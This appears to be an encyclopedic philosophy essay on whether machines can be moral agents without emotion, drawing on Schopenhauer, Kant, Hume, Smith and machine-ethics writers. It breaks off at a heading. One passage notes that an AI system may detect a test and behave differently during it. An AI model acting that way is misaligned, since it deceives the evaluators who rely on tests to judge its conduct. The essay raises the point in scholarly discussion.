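# Can machines be moral agents without emotion? The argument from emotion and Schopenhauer's ethics of compassion

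## What does the argument say, and what do its terms mean?

The argument from emotion belongs to machine ethics, the field that studies how machines ought to behave and whether they can behave morally at all. The argument is that morality rests on emotion and machines have no emotions, so machines cannot act morally. The claim about morality is much older than computers. The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860), for example, held that compassion is the only source of morally worthy action. The claim about machines now matters in practice because engineers build robots and software for work in which a person would sometimes face a moral decision, such as nursing, teaching and war.

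*The ethical robot* (Buckley and Eckhardt, 2010) describes how the philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson programmed Nao, a toddler-sized robot, to respond when a home-care patient refuses prescribed medicine. The robot reminds the patient, and if the patient still refuses, it either does nothing more or notifies someone such as a doctor. Three duties bear on the choice: letting the patient have the benefit of the medicine, preventing the harm that might follow from missing it, and respecting the patient's autonomy. The Andersons had a learning program derive a general principle from ethicists' information about particular dilemmas, rather than ranking the duties by hand. A related program of theirs advises health workers. According to Amanda Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, it learned to recommend challenging a patient's decision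 if the decision is not fully autonomous and there is either any breach of the duty not to harm or a severe breach of the duty to benefit.

Robots with a similar job have since reached people's homes. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) describes ElliQ, a talking robot that looks like a desk lamp and provides company for older people who live alone. It tracks the user's medicines and can notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell. Its maker's code of ethics promises that the user's benefit is paramount and that the user's wishes guide every decision. Those two promises can conflict in the case of the refused medicine.

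Suppose a robot in this position calls the doctor against the patient's wish, and this is the right thing to do, but the robot feels no worry about the patient and no reluctance to override her. According to the argument from emotion, the robot does what a good nurse would do but does not act morally.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. Acting morally requires emotion.
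2. Machines lack emotion.
3. Therefore machines cannot act morally.

The argument's form is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. If everything that acts morally has emotions, then something without emotions does not act morally. A critic therefore has to deny a premise or show that a word changes meaning partway through the argument.

That could happen in two places. The first is the word "emotion". Suppose morality requires only alertness to other people's distress, while machines lack only the inner feeling of distress. Both premises would then be true, each in its own sense of "emotion", but the conclusion would not follow. The second is the step from "lack" to "cannot". The premise that machines lack emotion describes them as they are, whereas the conclusion is that they cannot be moral agents. To support that conclusion, the premise must be that machines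 *could not* have emotions. Otherwise the conclusion applies only to machines as engineers build them now.

So nearly everything depends on what "requires" and "lack" mean, and before that on what it is to act morally.

### Moral agents, moral patients and Moor's four levels

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can act morally. A newborn is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, while a healthy adult is both.

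Sharkey (2017), in *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*, thinks that nothing can be a moral agent without being a moral patient. On this account, humans and other mammals care first about their own bodies, and morality develops as they extend that care to their young and then to others. A robot would suffer nothing if someone removed one of its wheels, so this development could not begin in a robot. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues, by contrast, that future military robots could deserve blame for a war crime even though they would feel no pain and would not be moral patients.

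Philosophers have not agreed on a full list of conditions for moral agency. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* lists the usual candidates: personhood, autonomy, self-awareness or consciousness, sensitivity to moral reasons, and the capacity to experience emotions. The argument from emotion rests on the claim that moral agency requires the last of these.

Many writers on machine ethics distinguish grades of agency rather than give an all-or-nothing answer. The best-known scheme is the philosopher James Moor's. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) begins with *ethical impact agents*, whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations built into their design, as a cash machine does when it checks the account and pays out the correct amount.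 *Explicit ethical agents* can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Moor's example is the robots of Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. *Full ethical agents*, such as normal adult humans, do all this and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something).

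The Andersons designed their medication robot to be an explicit ethical agent, though Sharkey finds the range of its decisions disappointingly narrow. In 2009 Moor still called a sophisticated explicit ethical agent futuristic. That is out of date, at least by one of Moor's own tests, whether a machine can give reasons for its moral decisions, since current language models produce such reasons on request.

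Explicit ethical agents resemble what writers in the field call functional moral agents, systems that detect morally relevant facts and act on them, whether or not they are conscious or responsible. A defender of the argument from emotion can accept that such systems exist and still deny that they are moral agents. Wandmacher (2016) goes further in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, arguing against Moor that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all.

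### What "requires" could mean

"Acting morally requires emotion" can express at least five claims, depending on what emotion is supposed to be necessary for. The robot and the refused medicine can illustrate each of them.

- Moral worth is the credit an action earns from its motive, as distinct from its being the right thing to do. A nurse who calls the doctor only to escape a reprimand does the right thing and earns no such credit. If credit comes only from a motive like compassion, a robot that feels none can do right all day and never earn any. Schopenhauer's thesis belongs here.
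- Moral judgement and understanding are a matter of seeing that the call is right and grasping why. A program might sort a thousand cases of refused medicine correctly and still, on this view, have no more idea of what makes them right than a thermometer has of fever.
- Motivation is what carries a person from the judgement to the deed. Someone can know perfectly well that the doctor should hear of this and stay in the chair. In people, guilt or pity often supplies the push. In a robot the program links the verdict to the action, and it is a fair question whether anything is then missing.
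- Noticing comes before any of this. The patient says that she is fine, but her voice is flat and yesterday's lunch is still on the table. Concern for her may be what makes a carer see these things as signs of trouble.
- Responsibility comes afterwards, if the call turns out to have been a mistake. We blame people partly in the expectation that they can feel guilt and regret, and can change because of it. Blame that meets neither may have no proper target.

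These points are separable, so evidence on one settles little about the others. A system could notice and judge very well yet deserve no credit for anything it does, and emotion could be necessary for moral worth but irrelevant to responsibility. An experiment on how feelings steer attention, for example, has no direct bearing on what makes an action praiseworthy.

The premise draws on a long dispute in moral philosophy. Sentimentalism is the family of views on which moral judgement or moral value depends on emotion. Its classic author, David Hume (1711–1776), held that moral distinctions come from feeling and not from reason. On his account, we call a character good or bad because it stirs approval or disapproval in us when we consider it generally and set aside our own interests.

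Moral rationalism is the family of views on which reason can discover moral requirements and move us to meet them. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that reason can do both by itself. For Kant, an action has moral worth when the agent does it from duty, and a kind act done only from warm feeling has none. Whatever they think about machines, sentimentalists have a reason to accept the premise that morality requires emotion, and rationalists have a reason to reject it.

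The argument's premise is the *necessity claim*, that nothing can act morally without emotion. People easily confuse it with the weaker *improvement claim*, that emotion makes moral decisions better, though they are possible without it. Only the necessity claim supports the conclusion that machines without emotion cannot be moral. The improvement claim implies only that they will decide less well than they might with emotion, which is a reason for caution about where to use them. Moor holds something close to the improvement claim without the necessity claim. He concedes that robots without empathy would sometimes overlook human needs, but thinks they might still make good ethical decisions in limited situations. One can also reject both claims. The philosopher Don Howard, in Big Questions Online's *Can Machines Become Moral?* (2016), reads Plato and Kant as thinking that emotion always clouds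 moral reasoning, and if he is right, they reject both.

### What "lack" could mean

An emotion such as fear, guilt or pity typically combines an appraisal of a situation (the dog is dangerous), a readiness to act (the legs tense to run) and a feeling (the fright itself). Theories of emotion differ over which of these is essential, so they also differ over what a machine would have to lack to be without emotion.

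If a care robot's software rates a missed dose as dangerous and then moves a call for help to the top of its task list, the robot has at least a rough counterpart of an emotion's appraisal and readiness to act. This does not show that it feels anything, because feelings involve phenomenal consciousness, which means there is something it is like to be in a given state. A *functional emotion* is an internal state that influences behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not it is felt. Someone who says that machines lack emotion may mean that they have no functional emotions, or only that they feel nothing, and these two claims require quite different evidence. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, gives the name "naïve argument" to the common inference that machines cannot have emotions because they have no capacity for feelings, and says that this inference needs critical examination.

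Writers on robots often use "empathy" and "emotion" interchangeably, so empathy also needs a careful definition. Affective empathy is feeling something of what another person feels. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels without having to feel it, and a skilled swindler may have plenty of it. Moor suggests giving robots a cognitive substitute for empathy, a database of human needs and the behavioural signs to watch for, so that a robot could infer what it does not feel. Compassion, or *Mitleid* in Schopenhauer's German, is stronger than either kind of empathy because it means being moved directly by another's suffering as if it were one's own.

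According to Sharkey, the philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that morality requires emotion but not empathy. Prinz considers empathy a weak and biased motive, and thinks moral judgements about offensive behaviour are more likely to rest on anger or disapproval. On this view, a complete lack of affective empathy would not by itself count against a machine being a moral agent, but the machine would still need other emotions.

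### What "cannot" could mean, and who has argued it

The conclusion has three readings, which differ greatly in how much they exclude. The most modest covers only present machines. In *The heart of an AI*, Barbosa and Costa (2024) argue that AI "at the moment" cannot develop a moral sense or make appropriate moral judgements, because it lacks the capacity for moral emotions such as sympathy. They draw on Hume and on Adam Smith, who held that we judge other people's conduct by entering into their feelings. Of the five roles, their argument mainly concerns judgement and understanding. Because the claim is about present machines, it has to be checked again for each new generation.

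On a second reading, no machine without phenomenal consciousness can act morally, however intelligent it is. This reading depends on the claim that morality requires the felt part of emotion. A conscious machine, if one is possible, might still act morally, but unfelt functional emotions would not be enough.

The broadest reading excludes all machines, usually on biological grounds. Sharkey follows the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the neurochemistry by which mammals bond with their young and feel anxious when those close to them are in danger. Robots have no living bodies, Sharkey reasons, so they feel no pain and cannot empathise with ours. Without guilt or regret, they cannot reflect on what they have done and build their own moral framework. Danaher (2019), in *Should we create artificial moral agents?*, considers the biology "a bit of a red herring". In Danaher's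 reconstruction, the real premise is that moral agency depends on emotions, particularly those that people direct at one another, such as sympathy, shame and resentment, and Sharkey adds the assumption that only biological beings can have them. Sharkey does admit that it is difficult to rule out a future robot that someone trains or raises to be moral.

Howard argues that what artificial intelligence can do is always an empirical question, and objects to anyone asserting in advance of research that it cannot do something. Confident denials of this kind have a poor record in the history of science. In the 1830s, Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the sun, just as other scientists were developing the spectroscopy that revealed it. Howard's objection is stronger against a prediction about engineering than against the view that emotion by its nature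 belongs to living things. That view is a claim about what the word "emotion" covers, and a laboratory result alone would not settle it.

Outside academic philosophy, the argument has been used mainly in the campaign against autonomous weapons. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer who works on arms control, holds that robots should not decide on their own to kill. In Sharkey's summary, Docherty's reason is that robots lack emotion and empathy and so could not truly understand the value of a life they took, whereas people feel the weight of harming someone and often hold back. This reasoning combines two of the five roles, understanding and motivation.

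Some writers accept the premise about morality but reject the one about machines. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, lists four requirements for moral agency: a body, the ability to learn, empathy, and an orientation towards the good. But the empathy DeBaets describes requires only a rudimentary grasp that others have thoughts and needs, sensors that could detect body language, signs of stress and tone of voice, and a disposition to respond. On this account, a machine could meet the requirement while "avoiding the problem of consciousness entirely". Sharkey would answer that such a machine only behaves as if it cared.

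## Can an action have moral worth without compassion?

Schopenhauer argues by elimination that only compassion can give an action moral worth. He claims that people act only from egoism, malice or compassion. He rules out the first two because an act done for one's own benefit earns no moral credit and an act done to hurt someone is wicked. His proof depends on this list of motives being complete. If people can also act from duty, or from a settled concern for others that they do not feel at the time, then a machine's actions might also have moral worth without compassion.

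### Is the list of motives complete?

Welchman, in *Schopenhauer's Moral Philosophy*, explains that the list of motives comes from two distinctions. A person can want good or harm, and can want it for himself or for someone else. This makes four possible motives, but Schopenhauer's proof includes only three, leaving out the wish to harm oneself. He added it in a later note, calling it asceticism and treating it as a matter for religion rather than for ethics in the narrow sense. The omission barely weakens the proof, because nobody proposes self-harm as the hidden source of kindness and justice.

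A more serious doubt concerns Schopenhauer's assumption that only somebody's good or harm can move a will. All four of his motives aim at one or the other. But a man who keeps a promise to a dead friend, when no living person will gain or lose by it, does not obviously aim at anyone's good. Schopenhauer would call him an egoist. In his view, people who obey an absolute command fear the consequences of disobeying, people who uphold a useful rule expect to profit from it some day, and people who act from a sense of their own dignity are protecting their pride. This is no doubt true of many people, but the list of motives is complete only if it is true of everyone who ever acted on principle, and Schopenhauer himself conceded that we can observe only deeds, never motives.

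The third motive on the list is also ambiguous. Schopenhauer first defines it by its aim, which is the good of another person for that person's own sake. He then argues that another's good can move me directly only if I suffer with him, and from there on he treats the motive as a feeling. Suppose a nurse at the end of a double shift gets up once more to turn a patient so that he will not get bedsores. She wants nothing for herself and is too tired to feel anything for him. Her motive fits Schopenhauer's first definition of compassion even though she feels none. He could say that her concern is left over from compassion she felt earlier, which is plausible for a nurse. But that reply makes compassion a lasting disposition, and he gives no argument that only past feeling could produce one.

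An unfeeling machine could perhaps act from the third motive if that motive is just to have another's good as one's final aim, but not if it has to be shared suffering. Schopenhauer's argument by elimination supports only the first reading, since it rules out the agent's own good and another's harm as aims of a worthy action, and nothing more.

Schopenhauer's account of shared suffering has another awkward consequence. He held that only a person's pain or need moves us directly, and that we are indifferent to happiness as such. A teacher who stays late to help a gifted and perfectly cheerful pupil learn more would have to be moved by some need in the pupil, or by a personal tie. Schopenhauer could find such a need, because he thought every wish is a kind of suffering, but few readers will accept that unless they already share his pessimism.

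### Does identifying with others turn compassion into egoism?

Schopenhauer thought that individuals only appear to be separate and that underneath, everything is one will. He explained compassion as partly seeing through this appearance. Welchman reports an old objection. If I help you because I regard you as identical with me, I have no one else to feel with, and my motive is egoistic. Schopenhauer's follower August Becker raised this point in their correspondence, and Julian Young presses it hardest among recent commentators.

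Schopenhauer describes compassion better than he explains it. The Italian writer Ubaldo Cassina had argued that in compassion we imagine ourselves in the sufferer's place and then feel an imagined pain of our own. Schopenhauer answered that we never lose sight of who is suffering, and that we feel the pain as the other person's. Since his account keeps the two people distinct, the charge of egoism fails. But the account leaves compassion unexplained, and without his metaphysics he has no reason to insist that identification is the *only* way one person's good can become another's motive. Welchman concludes that Schopenhauer is at his best as a psychologist of compassion and self-deception, rather than as a systematic moral philosopher.

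Other scholars have tried to keep more of Schopenhauer's system. Sandra Shapshay reads him as a moral realist, for whom compassion reveals a value that other living beings really have. If she is right, compassion is a way of discovering that value, and we can ask whether there are others. Paul Guyer argues that Schopenhauer exaggerated his distance from Kant, because compassion in Schopenhauer's account rests on an insight into how things are, while Kant's practical reason works in human beings partly through feeling.

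Schopenhauer thought that a person's character is inborn and unalterable, and that every action follows from it by necessity. To save responsibility, he claimed that each of us chose that character in a free act outside time. According to Welchman, Christopher Janaway proposes dropping this claim and accepting that we are sometimes responsible for what we never chose. This would remove the familiar objection that a machine can't be responsible merely because someone else fixed its character, since on this view nobody chooses the character they act from.

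### Can compassion yield justice?

We feel compassion most easily for people we can see, but justice often concerns people we cannot see or do not like. A judge who pities the young man in the dock may forget the shopkeepers he robbed, and a tax inspector who pities every debtor will be unfair to those who paid. More compassion does not obviously help, because people on both sides suffer and the feeling includes no rule for how to divide our compassion between them.

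Schopenhauer argues that a just person acts on principle rather than waiting to feel compassion each time, because it would often come too late. Knowing from experience what injustice does to people, the person adopts a rule of harming no one and keeps to it through reason. Schopenhauer compares principles to a reservoir that stores water from a spring that does not always flow. Compassion is therefore only potentially present in a single just act. It becomes active again when the person's commitment to the rule weakens, as when someone tempted to keep a lost purse pictures its owner's distress.

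This is a reasonable account of how honest people live, but it weakens the proof. Schopenhauer now allows that an act can have moral worth even if the agent feels nothing while doing it, as long as compassion lies behind the principle. The emotionless machine then differs from the just man only in its history. Its principles came from other people's compassion, through their laws, books and instructions to engineers. Schopenhauer would certainly reply that a borrowed principle gives an act no moral worth, because the compassion behind it must be the agent's own. He may be right, but that is a further claim, which the proof does not establish.

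The reply through principles also does not explain why the rule protects *everyone*. Pity for a particular person gives us a reason to spare that person. Extending equal protection to strangers and enemies requires generalising, which is the work of reason. Schopenhauer comes close to admitting this. He denies that animals have a conscious morality because they cannot form abstract principles, and he calls principles indispensable to a moral life. So on his own theory, compassion alone does not make a moral agent in the full sense.

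### Kant's philanthropist

Kant traced moral worth to duty rather than compassion. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagines a philanthropist who can still help people in need but whose own grief has ended all his sympathy for others. If the man makes himself help anyway, simply because he ought to, then according to Kant his action has genuine moral worth for the first time.

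Schopenhauer called this an "apotheosis of unkindness". He also thought it incoherent. As Welchman explains, he held that a command makes sense only with a threat or a promise attached, so anyone who obeys one is acting out of self-interest. On this view, Kant's duty is a leftover from the Ten Commandments with the lawgiver removed. Welchman compares the complaint with one the philosopher Michael Stocker made in 1976. In Stocker's best-known example, a hospital patient is delighted to have a visitor until learning that the visitor came out of duty, not friendship.

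Kant's view is less perverse than these objections suggest. His example of the grieving man isolates the motive of duty. While the man felt sympathy, nobody could tell whether he would have helped without it. Once his sympathy is gone and he still helps, duty is the only motive left. This doesn't imply that he was a worse man when he was happier. Kant's worry is that sympathy leads to the right action only by luck. The philosopher Barbara Herman illustrates this with a passer-by who sees someone struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night and immediately wants to help. The wish is kind, but the person with the load may be a thief. Sympathy responds only to the struggle, so the passer-by needs something else to judge whether helping is right.

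If Kant is correct, compassion is not necessary for moral worth. But his later writings make it very hard to maintain that he would have no objection to a moral agent with no feelings at all.

### Feeling in Kant's ethics

Kant held that in human beings the moral law works through a feeling, which he called respect. Reason produces this feeling when we recognise that the law binds us, whereas fear and affection come from things we happen to want. Respect is painful because it humbles our self-conceit, and uplifting because the law comes from our own reason. Ware (2014) points to a puzzle in this account. Kant insists that moral motivation must proceed from the feeling of respect, and also that to act out of respect is simply to recognise the law's authority. It is hard to see how respect can be both a feeling and this recognition.

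In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) Kant goes further and lists four feelings that a person needs in order to be bound by duty at all:

- moral feeling, which is pleasure or displeasure at the thought that one's action agrees or conflicts with the law;
- conscience;
- love of one's neighbour;
- respect for oneself.

Human beings have a duty to cultivate these feelings but cannot have a duty to acquire them, because a being without them could not be put under any duty. A human being with no moral feeling would, in Kant's phrase, be morally dead.

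In the same book, Kant denies that we have a duty to suffer along with others. If a friend is in pain and I cannot help, sharing the pain only makes two people suffer instead of one. Yet he thinks we have an indirect duty to cultivate our natural sympathy, and he tells his readers to seek out the places where the poor live and not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons. He reasons that nature gave us sympathy to do what the thought of duty alone might not accomplish. This is the improvement claim applied to human beings, since sympathy makes people better at doing their duty but does not give their actions worth. Respect and the four preconditions, by contrast, are necessary, because without them a human being could not act from duty at all.

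Schönecker (2022), in *Kant's Argument from Moral Feelings*, uses these passages to argue against moral machines. In his reading, human beings know through reason what the moral law requires, and the feeling of respect makes them aware that it binds them. He concludes that computers, which have no feelings, could at most act in accordance with duty, not from duty. *Why Kant Is Not a Moral Intuitionist* disputes this interpretation. It agrees that respect makes us feel the law's obligatory character, but holds that we know the law's validity by reason. Even if Schönecker is wrong about how we know our duty, feeling may still be what allows the law to move a human will.

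Schönecker's other premise, that computers have no feelings, rests on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room, and she learns something new when she first sees red. Schönecker infers from this that if we know completely how a computer works, we can rule out that it has feelings. The inference is weak, because Mary could not learn what red looks like from her complete knowledge of the brain, yet brains have experiences.

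### The holy will

Kant's preconditions apply to beings like us, who have desires that can conflict with morality. He also described a *holy will*, such as God's, which has no contrary inclinations and necessarily agrees with the moral law. Such a will has no duties, because "ought" expresses a pressure on someone who might do otherwise.

Benossi and Bernecker (2022), in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, reject the idea that a machine without emotions fits this description. Such a machine might seem to fit because it has no greed, fear or vanity to overcome, and so perhaps does not need the feelings that help us overcome them. Benossi and Bernecker note that robots, unlike God and the angels, are objects we can perceive, though they allow that this difference may be accidental. Their main objection is that robots do have something like inclinations. A self-driving car may have one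 rule that protects human life and another that makes the ride comfortable, and the two can conflict.

That last point does not seem decisive. An engineer could rank the rules so strictly that comfort never took priority, and the result would still not be a holy will. Having no inclinations against the moral law is not enough, since a pocket calculator has none either. A will is holy in Kant's sense because its own reason wills the good. The absence of temptation merely leaves that reason unopposed, and removing a machine's emotions does not supply it.

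For Kant, therefore, an emotionless machine could qualify as a moral agent in two ways, both difficult. If its will is like ours, it needs something that lets the moral law motivate it, as a feeling does in us. A machine whose will is like a holy will would not need feeling, but its reason would have to be free and give itself the law.

### Could there be a Kantian machine?

Some writers on machine ethics have found Kant attractive for the simpler reason that his test for right action looks like a procedure. The agent states the *maxim* of an action, the principle he would be acting on, and asks whether everyone could act on it without contradiction. In 2006 Thomas Powers examined how a computer might run such a test and sort maxims into forbidden, permitted and required. Schönecker, despite his doubts, grants that such a machine seems possible.

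Even if a program could reliably pick out the permitted maxims, it would still only conform to duty. Benossi and Bernecker hold that robots cannot act from duty because they lack autonomy. For Kant, autonomous beings are bound only by laws they give to themselves. Whether engineers write a robot's principles by hand or the robot learns them from data, the principles ultimately come from what Kant called an "alien hand". Schönecker adds that moral action requires freedom from natural causes, and that no computer has this freedom.

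Someone could accept these objections about freedom without believing that morality needs emotion. Benossi and Bernecker call the general argument from emotion a dubious move. They point out that psychopaths may be responsible for what they do although their emotional lives are badly impaired, while babies have normal feelings and are not responsible for anything. The objections about freedom might also rule out human beings, since we get our principles from parents, schools and evolution, and our brains obey the laws of physics too. Kant answered that we are still free when we consider ourselves apart from the world of appearances. Anyone who doubts that answer has no reason to apply the standard of freedom to machines alone.

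Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same tradition. They point out that in duty-based ethics, moral constraints are internal to autonomy, so a machine that was autonomous in this demanding sense would be ethical. People fear that autonomous machines will become a law unto themselves because they picture autonomy as freedom from every constraint, including ethics. Hooker and Kim's argument does not show that anyone can build a machine that is autonomous in the duty-based sense.

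Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that machine ethics needs a moral theory that engineers can implement and that also permits them to build the machine, and that Kant's theory fails the second condition. If the machine were rational and free, it would be a person, and Kant forbids using a person merely as a means to other people's ends. It would therefore be wrong to manufacture one to drive a taxi. If the machine were not rational and free, building it would not be wrong in this way, but it would not be a Kantian moral agent.

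### Commitment that holds when circumstances change

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) tries to explain how a being could act from principle without feeling, and to do so without Kant's metaphysics of freedom. It begins from the political philosopher John Rawls, who counted as full members of society all those with two capacities, a sense of justice and a conception of what is good for them. A sense of justice includes an effective desire to act *from* the principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. The question is whether a being that feels nothing could have such a desire.

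Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that Rawls distinguished acting from principles from merely complying with them in order to exclude citizens who keep to fair terms only while it suits them, and who will defect as soon as the balance of power shifts. Such people are a problem because their compliance is fragile, whatever they feel while complying. On this reading, people act from the principles if they are disposed to keep to them across the whole range of circumstances, including when they would gain by breaking them. In people, conscious feelings may support this disposition. In a machine, training, a written constitution or a monitor that blocks forbidden actions could support it instead.

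An advantage of this account is that researchers can test for the disposition. They can place a system in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in the next, and see whether it still respects the other side's rights. They can also examine its internal representations and intervene on them to find out which considerations produce its decision. Nobody can do this with human beings, and Kant thought we can never be certain even of our own motives. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not believe today's systems have the two capacities, and expect that engineers would have to design for them deliberately. They also acknowledge that a system may detect a test and behave differently during it.

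They raise an objection to their own view: behaviour may never be enough to distinguish acting for the right reasons from acting as those reasons would recommend. They answer it by pointing to why Rawls needed the distinction. This answer works for a theory of political stability but is less satisfying as an account of moral worth. A man who is certain that God will punish every injustice will be just all his life, whether he is in the majority or the minority, watched or unwatched. His commitment could hardly be more robust, yet both Kant and Schopenhauer would say that his actions have no moral worth, because he acts from fear for himself. The monitor that blocks forbidden actions raises a similar doubt, since constant guard can also make a prisoner's good conduct quite reliable.

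The internal evidence could help show why the system acts, as well as how reliably. If researchers found that it acted because of the other side's rights and not for some expected reward, they would have found something closer to a motive than any number of behavioural tests could reveal. This would not satisfy someone who thinks that a motive has to be felt.

### The consequentialist answer

Consequentialists hold that whether an action is right depends on its results, usually compared with those of the alternatives. John Stuart Mill, who defended the utilitarian version of this view, argued that someone who saves a drowning man does what is right whether he acts from duty or in the hope of being paid. We can judge the rescuer's character by his motive, but the motive does not change the morality of what he did.

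For consequentialists, a machine needs no emotion to act rightly. If the care robot calls the doctor and the patient is better off for it, the call was right. This does not refute Schopenhauer, whose thesis concerns moral worth, but consequentialists mostly think he attached too much importance to moral worth. They use praise and blame for practical reasons. Praising compassion encourages it, and compassionate people tend to do more good. With a machine, there may be better ways to get the same results, such as correcting its software.

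A consequentialist cannot object to bad motives as such. If a robot saved patients only because its maker wanted good publicity, it would act as rightly as any other robot that saved them. Many people feel that this view leaves something out, even if they would welcome the robot in a hospital.

### Caius, Titus and a machine

Schopenhauer tests his view on an invented case in which two young men, Caius and Titus, each plan to murder a rival in love but decide not to. Caius stops for a philosopher's reason, such as that his principle could not be a law for all rational beings, while Titus stops out of pity. Schopenhauer expects every honest reader to prefer Titus.

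The example can be extended to a third lover, who orders his household robot to poison his rival's coffee. The robot feels nothing, and it could carry out the order without anyone finding out. It identifies the order as one that would kill a person, refuses, and gives that as its reason. None of the theories was made for this case, so what follows applies them to it rather than reporting what the philosophers said.

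Schopenhauer would deny that the robot's refusal has moral worth, because compassion did not produce it. He would find it harder to explain what did produce it. The robot gains nothing by refusing and wishes nobody harm, so none of his three motives explains the refusal. He would have to say either that his list of motives is incomplete or that the refusal is not an action, and he would surely say that it is not an action. He thinks motives act on a will, and a robot that nothing can benefit or hurt has no will for them to act on.

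The case also shows that we need compassion partly to restrain our other motives. Schopenhauer distinguishes two degrees of compassion. In its first degree, it keeps us from inflicting the injuries that egoism and malice would otherwise lead us to inflict. Titus needed pity because jealousy had already brought him to the point of murder. A man without pity is dangerous because nothing in him opposes his selfishness, but a machine without pity need not be dangerous in the same way if it also lacks egoism and malice. Compassion in its second degree, however, moves people to help, and an absence of selfishness is not enough to do that. A machine with no motives would not poison the rival, but it also would not call an ambulance if he were choking. To help him, it would need something in place of compassion, even if only a goal that an engineer wrote.

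Kant would rank the two men the other way round. Titus's pity is amiable and deserves encouragement, but he might have gone ahead if the rival had been less pitiable. Caius, if he is honest about his reason, acted from duty. The robot's refusal agrees with duty, but its moral worth depends on whether the robot's own reason is the source of the law it follows. If the robot only ran a test that someone installed, Kant would see no moral worth in the refusal. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would want to repeat the order under other conditions, for example when the owner threatens to scrap the robot or when the rival has behaved abominably.

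A consequentialist would first note that all three rivals are alive. Assuming that nothing better would have come of their deaths, all three refusals were equally right. But the agents may act differently next time. Titus may feel no pity for a victim he never has to picture. Caius may find a cleverer argument for killing. The robot may refuse a thousand such orders and then carry out one that its owner has worded differently.

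Schopenhauer also asked his readers to which of the two men they would rather entrust their own fate. He assumed that the man they chose would also be the one with the purer motive. That assumption can fail once the robot is included in the comparison, because a rival who had seen its record might prefer to entrust his fate to it and still admire only Titus.

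## Does judging or understanding right and wrong require feeling?

The robot that refused to poison the coffee said that the drink would kill a man, which is a good reason. A sentimentalist may doubt that the robot understood this reason. Perhaps the fact that an act would kill someone counts against it only for those who can feel horror at a death, and the robot merely produced the right words. This doubt concerns judgement, understanding and motivation, and it would remain even if moral worth did not depend on compassion.

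The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) introduces the subject with a story the primatologist Frans de Waal tells about J., a handyman in a French seaside town. J. spends a whole day fitting a skylight for a neighbour he barely knows. The neighbour and his wife eat lunch without offering him any, and J. asks for no payment. A few days later the neighbour suggests that he and J. take a scuba-diving course together. J. says he would love to but can't afford it, and the neighbour goes alone.

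Most people who hear this feel some annoyance at the neighbour and also think that he acted wrongly. Sentimentalists believe the two are closely connected but disagree about how. Some hold that feeling causes the judgement, others that the judgement consists of a feeling, that feeling is how we know the judgement is true, or that facts about people's feelings make it true. A person can accept any of these claims without the others. If the judgement consists of a feeling, a machine without feelings cannot make it, but if human feelings only make the judgement true, the machine might find out that the neighbour acted wrongly by studying people.

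### Hume on reason and motivation

Hume argued that moral distinctions cannot come from reason alone, because they influence what we do and reason alone does not. We use reason to discover facts and work out what follows from them. Knowing that J. has had no lunch will not by itself make anyone invite him to the table. They must also want something, such as for J. not to go hungry.

Rationalists answer Hume's argument in two ways. Kant held that reason alone can move us. Others deny that a moral judgement has to move the person who makes it, since a cynic can apparently agree that he ought to repay what he owes and feel no inclination to do so. But even if both answers fail, Hume's argument shows only that a moral agent needs a motive, and a motive need not be a noticeable feeling. Hume described "calm" passions, such as kindness to children, which we know more by their effects than by how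 they feel.

Hume's account of moral judgement gives feeling a larger role. We feel other people's pleasures and pains through sympathy, and we approve of character traits that reliably please the people around whoever has them. Sympathy is stronger for our friends than for strangers, so we correct for this by taking a point of view that others can share. We also think no less of an honest and generous man when he is in prison and can't do anyone any good. Sometimes our feelings don't follow the correction, and Hume says we then at least correct our language. A person can therefore give a sincere verdict without feeling it at the time. Hume would not have extended this to a being that had never felt approval, because it would have no feeling to correct, though it could still learn the corrected language from people who had felt approval.

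### Smith's impartial spectator

Adam Smith relied more on imagination. To judge J.'s resentment, I imagine myself in his place, and I approve of his resentment if I feel roughly the same there. To decide whether the neighbour deserves blame, I ask whether I can share J.'s resentment and whether I can enter into the neighbour's motives. My own reaction is not a safe standard, because I may be J.'s friend or owe the neighbour money. Smith appealed instead to what an informed and impartial spectator would feel.

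On Smith's account, the judge must be able to feel but need not feel something on every occasion. He gives the example of passing a stranger in the street who has just heard that his father is dead. We may be too busy to feel anything for him, yet we approve of his grief because we know from experience that we would share it if we stopped to consider his situation.

A machine might be able to apply Smith's standard without this ability. The standard is what an impartial spectator *would* feel, and one can predict a reaction without having it, as an allergist does. Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, considers using AI as an outside spectator that has learned from a wider range of circumstances than any one person meets. It would advise people and leave the responsibility with them. Tomczak warns that such a system may feed a society's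 biases back to it, and adds that following moral rules would not be enough, because there can be no true sympathy without an understanding of emotions. A program that predicted sympathy accurately would reach the same verdicts as Smith's spectator, but only as long as there were people whose sympathy it could study.

### Prinz on judgements as emotions

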